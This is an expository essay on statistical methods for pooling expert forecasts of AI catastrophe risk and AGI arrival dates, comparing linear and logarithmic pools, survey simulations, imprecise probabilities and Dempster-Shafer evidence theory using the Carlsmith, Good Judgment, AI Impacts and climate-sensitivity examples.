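In September 2022, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, had 21 of them separately forecast the same premises. They then debated the questions online with other superforecasters, and everyone made final forecasts in May 2023.

| | Carlsmith | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
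|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures above | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The final medians are higher than Carlsmith's figures for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. The superforecasters therefore accepted that powerful AI is coming and would be hard to make safe, but doubted that its failures would escalate and that humanity's loss of power would necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks the last question is largely about ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to them on it. That seems right, since a good record on geopolitical questions is little evidence of good judgement about which futures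 are worth having.

The product of the medians was at first three times the median overall forecast and later a fifth of it. A median of products has no fixed relation to a product of medians, so neither can replace the other.

Some forecasters also contradicted themselves. One gave an overall risk of 15% but probabilities for the premises that multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% with probabilities that multiply to 0.007%. Of the 21 forecasters, 18 gave probabilities for all six premises and an overall risk. Their overall risks average 2.6%, the products of their premises average 1.6%, and the product of the average premises is 1.1%. The overall risks differ from the products partly because people do not multiply in their heads, and it isn't obvious which to trust. Good Judgment asked the forecasters about a known worry, that people shown a long list of steps give each one a moderate probability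 without fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

The logarithmic pool is useless for these 18 forecasts because a single answer of 0% or 100% overrides all the others. One person put disempowerment at 0%, and four of the other premises each have at least one answer of 100%, so the pool puts those four premises at 100% and both disempowerment and the overall risk at 0%.

### Simulating risk from a survey

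In October 2022, Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, published the essay "Dissolving AI Risk" on an online forum under the name Froolow. Open Philanthropy gave it a $25,000 third prize in an essay competition, with the caveat that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

Bates thought that forecasters were ignoring their uncertainty about each premise. He surveyed 42 people from online communities where AI risk is a common concern, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed AI would be invented and excluded deliberate misuse. His simulation picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers. He repeated this 5,000 times, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations.

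Multiplying the typical answer to each question gave a risk of 18.7%, but the geometric mean of the odds across the simulations was 1.6%, and about half of the simulations were below 3%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He explained that high answers can't cancel out low ones when the probabilities are multiplied. If four steps each have a 60% chance and the fifth has a 10% chance, the product is 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise it even if that step is certain.

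The arithmetic is correct, but several commenters objected to the choice of average. They argued that the probability to act on is the mean of the simulations, which was 9.65%. One pointed out that the essay gave a 7.6% chance to worlds with a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone imply an overall risk of at least 2.7%, which is more than 1.6%.

Another gave an example with two coins. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. You win if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the average is 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth taking because its expected profit is $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to refuse the bet.

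Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that funders should prepare for a high-risk world and a low-risk world separately instead of planning for the average. This is a good reason to publish the spread, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%.

### Correlated answers and a disputed structure

The most serious objection was that Bates's simulation mixes different people's answers. A commenter imagined one forecaster who gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another who gives each 99%. Their overall risks average 47%, but drawing each step's answer at random from one of the two lowers the average to 2.6%, because this treats a dispute between two theories as six separate disputes over numbers.

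Bates called this the strongest argument against his method. He found more correlation between respondents' answers than chance would produce, but thought the correlations mostly involved one step and were too weak to overturn his conclusion. Another commenter suggested a more direct test by multiplying each respondent's own answers and comparing the results with the simulation.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
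|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates thought a difference of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. But mixing the answers almost halves the mean, much as it does for Carlsmith's reviewers. Even Jaime Sevilla, whose analysis of Metaculus forecasts favoured the logarithmic pool, recommends averaging probabilities when the models have mutually exclusive assumptions.

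Other critics rejected the chain itself. If each answer is a random number between 10% and 90%, the product of six answers averages about 1.6%, so much of the low estimate comes from the number of steps. One critic argued that several premises are not needed for a catastrophe, because somebody would build powerful AI out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and somebody would try an unsafe design even if alignment turned out to be easy. Listing everything humanity must get right would instead raise the estimate of catastrophe, because each added step would lower the probability of survival.

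Bates replied that people who prefer such a model should publish one, and that Carlsmith's was the only model he had found with explicit steps and probabilities. He also merged some premises to leave four, which made very low risks less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact number of steps, but merging premises doesn't test a model with several routes to catastrophe. Changing the structure can also lower the estimate. When another forum essay let the solution to alignment and the potential catastrophe arrive in either order, the estimated risk fell by about a third.

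Uncertainty about the premises is parameter uncertainty only for people who accept the list. Someone like Soares can fill in the form, but his answers would be about an argument he thinks is badly constructed. Bates acknowledged that he had barely addressed structural uncertainty.

### How a survey turns opinions into a date

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive raise similar problems, because each person's answer is a curve that rises over time. AI Impacts asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. Some named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance for three set dates. The analysts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves' probabilities of arrival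 by each year.

This is a linear pool. In the late 2023 survey, the pooled probability reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the previous year's survey, it reached 50% in 2060.

Unlike quantile averaging, this stops one answer of "the year 5000" from moving the result by decades. But a gamma distribution's cumulative probability always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks such machines may never exist.

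The pooled median is the year by which the average probability reaches 50%, which may be a year that few respondents expect. Suppose half of a panel expects arrival around 2030, with a standard deviation of two years, and half expects it around 2070, with a standard deviation of ten. If their forecasts follow bell curves, the pooled median is 2037 and the mean is 2050, although the pooled forecast gives only a 1.2% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2050. The median is also unstable, since it is 2033 if 55% of the panel belongs to the early group and 2057 if 45% does. A survey could therefore report a delay of 24 years because the mix of respondents changed slightly.

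Real forecasters are usually less sure, which fills in the gap between the groups. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo had a median of 2030 for powerful AI but gave it only a 77% chance of being feasible by 2070, leaving almost a quarter of his probability on later dates or never. The pooled median doesn't show whether the curve rises slowly because each forecaster is this uncertain or because confident forecasters disagree.

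### Forecasts of different events

The wording of the milestone can matter as much as the choice of pool. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the pooled median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would remain, so much of this gap probably comes from how the question was worded rather than from beliefs about AI.

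Good Judgment's superforecasters showed a similar gap. In May 2023 they gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by then and a 60% chance that it would exist by 2100. Their median arrival date is therefore before 2070 for Carlsmith's systems and between 2070 and 2100 for AGI. Carlsmith noted that the forecasts are compatible because the definitions differ, but he wondered whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

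Two prominent sets of forecasts from 2026 also define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its panel in April and May, used a demanding definition that requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

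The 2050 date is a conditional median, so a single person with the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. That person would put the even chance some years later, when the conditional probability reached 62.5%.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Kokotajlo that includes Lifland, focuses on an earlier milestone, when AI could do all the coding at a leading AI company. Both men have put their median dates for it within a few years of 2030. They base their forecasts largely on how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. They expect automated coding to speed up AI research, so that broader abilities follow soon afterwards.

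If one group forecasts an event for 2030 and another forecasts a different event for 2050, the average, 2040, is not a forecast of either event. Even if both groups had used one definition, the average would hide what they disagree about. They might disagree about quantities, such as when AI will automate coding or how long AGI will take after that, or about the model itself, such as whether automated coding speeds up research much at all.

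The analyst could ask each group when it would expect the institute's version of AGI if AI were doing all the coding at a leading company by 2030. If both said the early 2030s, the dispute would be mostly about when coding will be automated. If the panel still said 2050, the groups would have different models of what automated coding leads to, and seeing coding automated would not bring their dates together.

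The difference matters to a government that needs five years to set up a regulator. If it plans for 2040, it might wait until the mid-2030s to start, which would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right.

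## Replace the single distribution when pooling misleads

An analyst can avoid a misleading average, such as 2040 for forecasts of 2030 and 2050, without refusing to pool. The smallest change is to publish the individual forecasts alongside the pool. She can also let readers choose the weights, replace the single probability with a range, or use a measure that separates evidence from ignorance. These options are listed roughly from the most definite answer to the least.

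### Publish the pool with its components

For the camps centred on 1 and 4, the analyst can publish the linear pool next to each camp's curve and weight, and report that 90% of the pooled variance comes from the gap between the camps. This takes little extra work because, as Gneiting and Ranjan note, the linear pool is already the usual way to combine forecast distributions.

The components let readers update correctly on new evidence. After the earlier measurement of 3.5, a reader who has them can raise camp B's weight to 92% and the mean to 3.7. A reader who has only "mean 2.5, standard deviation 1.58" and assumes a bell curve would get a mean of 3.2, and wouldn't know that the measurement strongly favoured one camp.

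For a yes-or-no event, only the separate forecasts show that anyone disagreed. Someone quoting the pooled result, as the IPCC did with the sea-level forecast, can easily leave them out, so it helps to put them in the same sentence as the pool. For the AI forecasts, that sentence could be: "One group says about 20% and the other about 0.1%, which gives about 10% if you trust them equally."

### Pool within each camp and leave the weight open

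The analyst can also pool the forecasts inside each camp and let readers choose how much to trust each one. If a reader gives the concerned group a weight of *w*, and we take the two groups' medians as their forecasts, then

risk of catastrophe = 0.12% + *w* × 19.88%.

| Weight on the concerned group | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% |
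| 100% | 20% |

Often a reader doesn't need an exact weight. Suppose an official would fund a safety programme if the risk were above 1%. The formula gives a 1% risk when the concerned group's weight is 4.4%, so she only has to decide whether that group has more than about a 1 in 23 chance of being right.

The choice of pool inside each group matters less than the weight given to each group. If we use the groups' average forecasts (about 0.4% and 23%) instead of their medians, a 10% weight on the concerned group gives 2.7% instead of 2.1%. But pooling inside a group makes sense only if its members share a model, and not everyone in the concerned group did. A reader who suspects that both groups are wrong can add a third forecast with its own weight.

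One objection to letting the reader choose the weight is that she may be the person least able to do so, and she may choose the one that suits her. Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, warns that when scientists disagree, policymakers tend to focus on whichever results support their interests, and the press tends to present two sides to everything, which can make a small minority look like half the field. The analyst can reduce this risk by suggesting a weight and explaining why, so that an official who prefers 2% would have to defend it.

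### Keep a set of distributions

Some philosophers would use imprecise probabilities instead of choosing a weight. A person or group then holds a set of distributions rather than one. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler imagine two equally good meteorologists with the same data. One gives rain in Riga tomorrow a 40% chance and the other 55%. Elkin and Wheeler recommend that both adopt the set of both forecasts. Each would then pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and would sell one for no less than 55 cents. A meteorologist who sticks to 55% is ignoring a sign that she may be overpaying, since an equally good colleague refuses to pay more than 40 cents.

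To update the set, the analyst updates each distribution separately and then finds the new lowest and highest probabilities. For the two company directors whose product failed its safety test, the linear pool's chance of injuries depended on whether she pooled before or after updating. The set runs from 20% to 70% in either order, even if it also includes every weighted average of the directors' opinions. For reasons like this, Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* that a group's opinion need not always be a single distribution. However, the board can't tell from the set whether it is liable, because the 50% threshold lies inside the range.

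A set of distributions can also preserve independence. Elkin and Wheeler's meteorologists also disagree about a biased coin, but agree that it is independent of the weather. The linear pool would make the two dependent, as it did drought and instability, but each distribution in the set still treats them as independent. Weighted averages of the two distributions would not, so Elkin and Wheeler don't require the set to include them. They also accept that people should sometimes give up a shared judgment of independence, as when two people discover that they hold opposite beliefs about the contents of two identical urns.

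Publishing only the range can hide as much as publishing an average. Suppose two other forecasters also give rain 40% and 55%, but think the coin is related to the weather. If it lands heads, the first moves from 40% to 55% and the second from 55% to 40%. The range stays the same, although both forecasts have changed by 15 percentage points. The analyst should therefore publish the whole set and say who holds which forecast.

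### A range can learn slowly or grow wider

The main drawback is that a wide set rules out very little. For the two AI groups, the set runs from 0.12% to 20% and doesn't show whether 1% is a better guess than 15%.

Evidence may not help much. The measurement of 3.5 strongly favoured camp B, but both camps' distributions stay in the set because it has no weights for the evidence to change. The analyst can bring weights back by including only pools that give camp B between 10% and 90% of the weight. After the measurement, camp B's weight would be between 55% and 99%. This is an improvement, but she has to choose the 10% and 90% limits.

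Stewart and Nielsen (2018) describe cases in which evidence shrinks a set of probabilities towards a single one. But Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise probability in epistemology*, found shortcomings in the approach as an account of learning from experience. If someone starts with every possible opinion about a coin's bias, including extremely stubborn ones, her probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0% to 100% after ten heads in a row.

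New information can widen the range, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and, once tomorrow's weather is known, reveals only whether the two matched, meaning heads with rain or tails with dry weather. Both meteorologists give heads 50% beforehand. If the friend reports a match, the chance of heads equals the chance of rain, so the range becomes 40% to 55%. If there was no match, it equals the chance of dry weather, and the range becomes 45% to 60%. Anyone who keeps both forecasts therefore knows in advance that either answer will make her less sure about the coin.

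Supporters could reply that this is honest, since what she has learned ties the coin to something she knows little about. Elkin also argues that combined probabilities are likely to give decision-makers more precision than the evidence warrants. That is a fair objection to publishing only "10%", but it applies less when the component forecasts are published too.

### Separate evidence from ignorance

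Another option is to stop requiring the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets part of the total stay unassigned to either. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends this approach for AI because far more of the uncertainty comes from ignorance than from chance.

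Lohn gives the example of a die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank.

- The belief in a star is 1/6, because one face out of six definitely has one.
- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two faces definitely don't have one.
- Ignorance is the difference, 3/6.

If someone asked for the probability of a star, you might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has a star. But that answer doesn't show that there are three faces you haven't seen.

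For an AI catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet of certainty in a catastrophe (*C*), certainty in no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. Then

belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, and probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Experts with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both say 25%, but the first claims to know the odds, while the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn also shows that two groups can have the same belief in a catastrophe and give very different probabilities. For the AI groups' first forecasts, 0.1% and 25%, the triplets could be as follows.

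| | Certainty in catastrophe | Certainty in none | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

On these figures, the groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. This is hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks the concerned group probably did see more evidence for a catastrophe. But the example supports the brief's main recommendation, which is to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. The answers could help show where experts disagree, as conditional questions do.

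Asking for belief and plausibility doesn't solve the problem of accuracy. Lohn admits that these are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

### Combining beliefs can produce a new opinion

Evidence theory also has rules for combining experts, but they have the same problem as pools. Lohn's appendix gives an example in which two hypothetical experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. The analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, she multiplies the experts' figures.

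- Both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the belief in a catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance. If the analyst treats the remainder of each expert's belief as ignorance, there is no conflict and both rules give the same answer. Lohn also considers a middle case in which the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable, so 70% of each opinion becomes ignorance.

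| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty in no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty in no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Logarithmic pool | 5.2% | 75% |

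The same two forecasts can therefore give a belief of anything from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls such varied outcomes an important shortcoming.

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's forecast. Lohn defends it by arguing that two independent experts have each provided evidence against a catastrophe. But this argument, like Weatherson's advice to follow the stronger view, depends on the starting point, and it gives 4.2% only if both experts started from 50%. Suppose instead that both started from one in 1,000, and separate pieces of evidence raised them to 15% and 20%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence should then put the chance at about 98%.

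For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends extending the logarithmic pool to triplets by taking the weighted geometric mean of each entry and rescaling. This keeps the pooled belief between the experts' own figures.

Dempster's rule does no better with rival camps. If we treat the AI groups' final forecasts of 0.12% and 20% as assigning nothing to ignorance, it gives 0.03%, the same figure as extremising their logarithmic pool by a factor of 2. With Zadeh's two doctors, it puts a brain tumour at 100%, as the logarithmic pool does. Yager's rule does better with the AI groups, giving a belief of 0.02% and a plausibility of 20%, but an analyst could have read nearly the same range straight from the two forecasts.

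### Fuse each school of thought before combining them

Ha-Duong tried to design a method for pooling the forecasts of experts who hold rival theories. It assumes that experts within a school are reliable and share evidence, and that at least one of the competing schools is right. Ha-Duong tested it on the answers that sixteen climate experts gave Morgan and Keith in interviews about climate sensitivity.

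- Turn each expert's probabilities into a looser opinion, which puts some belief on the most likely range of values, some on that range plus the next most likely, and so on.
- Within each school, combine the opinions with a rule that counts shared evidence only once.
- Across schools, combine the results with a rule that keeps every value that any school allows.

The number of experts in a school has no direct effect on the result. If a second expert joined a school and gave exactly the same answers as an existing member, the result would not change. This deals with Keith's objection to counting experts.

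Ha-Duong sorted the sixteen experts into four schools. Three experts allowed for both cooling and extreme warming, four ruled out cooling but not extreme warming, eight gave narrower ranges, and one was certain that the sensitivity was below 1.5°C. In the results below, each range runs from belief to plausibility.

| | Below 1.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of the sixteen | 23% | 65% | 11% |
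| Dempster's rule, each expert 80% reliable | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Ha-Duong's method | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–61% |

Dempster's rule again puts more confidence in the middle range than any expert did, since none gave it a probability above 90%. Ha-Duong's method avoids this false confidence but rules out almost nothing. The lone expert's certainty is enough to make the lowest range fully plausible and leave the middle range with zero belief.

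Ha-Duong also considers the method useless, or at least highly unstable, without its first step. Applied to the experts' original probabilities, it gave a belief of at least 79% in a sensitivity below 1.5°C, although none of the other fifteen experts had given it more than 38%. Members of the larger schools contradicted each other so much that their opinions nearly cancelled out, while the lone expert's school had no internal disagreement.

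The schools came from the shapes of the experts' answers, not from their theories. The grouping matters because merging the first two schools cut the plausibility of a sensitivity above 4.5°C from 61% to 15%. Ha-Duong suggests finding the schools through interviews, co-authorship records, and the experts' own knowledge of their field. That would be a better basis for grouping and would help an analyst who wanted to pool within camps.

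### An official still has to act

The main objection to ranges is that a person who must act needs a single number, or a rule that does the same job. Elkin and Wheeler's meteorologists can refuse to trade between 40 and 55 cents, but an official often has no such option. If she would fund the safety programme only when the risk was above 1%, and her range is 0.12% to 20%, not funding it amounts to acting as if the risk were below 1%.

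Even a gambler can lose out by refusing bets. Suppose someone offers the meteorologists two tickets at 46 cents each, one that pays €1 if it rains and one that pays €1 if it stays dry. Their lower probabilities are 40% for rain and 45% for dry weather, so they will refuse both tickets if they consider each on its own. Buying both would guarantee a profit of 8 cents, because the tickets cost 92 cents together and one of them is certain to pay €1.

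Rules for choosing with a range tend to reduce it to a single number. Under a worst-case rule, the official would use 20%, which gives the concerned group all the weight. Other rules that Ha-Duong describes list the acceptable actions without choosing among them. For the safety programme, the list would include both funding it and not funding it.

Many researchers in evidence theory accept the objection and convert beliefs back into probabilities before deciding. *Hierarchical DSmP transformation for decision-making under uncertainty* (2012), which proposes one such conversion, calls this step crucial. But different conversions give different probabilities. For the star on the half-seen die, Lohn's formula gives 33%, splitting the ignorance equally between "star" and "no star" gives 42%, and rescaling the plausibilities to add up to 1 gives 44%.

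The gap is much larger when ignorance is high. With the hypothetical triplets for the AI groups, an equal split would raise the sceptics from 0.1% to 25% and the concerned group from 25% to 50%. An expert who admitted to knowing nothing would also come out at 50%, so ignorance could be mistaken for concern.

The same conversion works on Ha-Duong's result. Splitting each portion of belief equally among the temperature ranges it covers gives 29% below 1.5°C, 56% from 1.5 to 4.5°C and 15% above 4.5°C. These figures are within nine percentage points of the linear pool's, but they depend on how the analyst divides up the scale. Ha-Duong used seven narrow ranges, and using only the three broad ones raises the 29% to 40% from the same expert answers. An official who needs a number would do better with a linear pool whose weights she can see and change.
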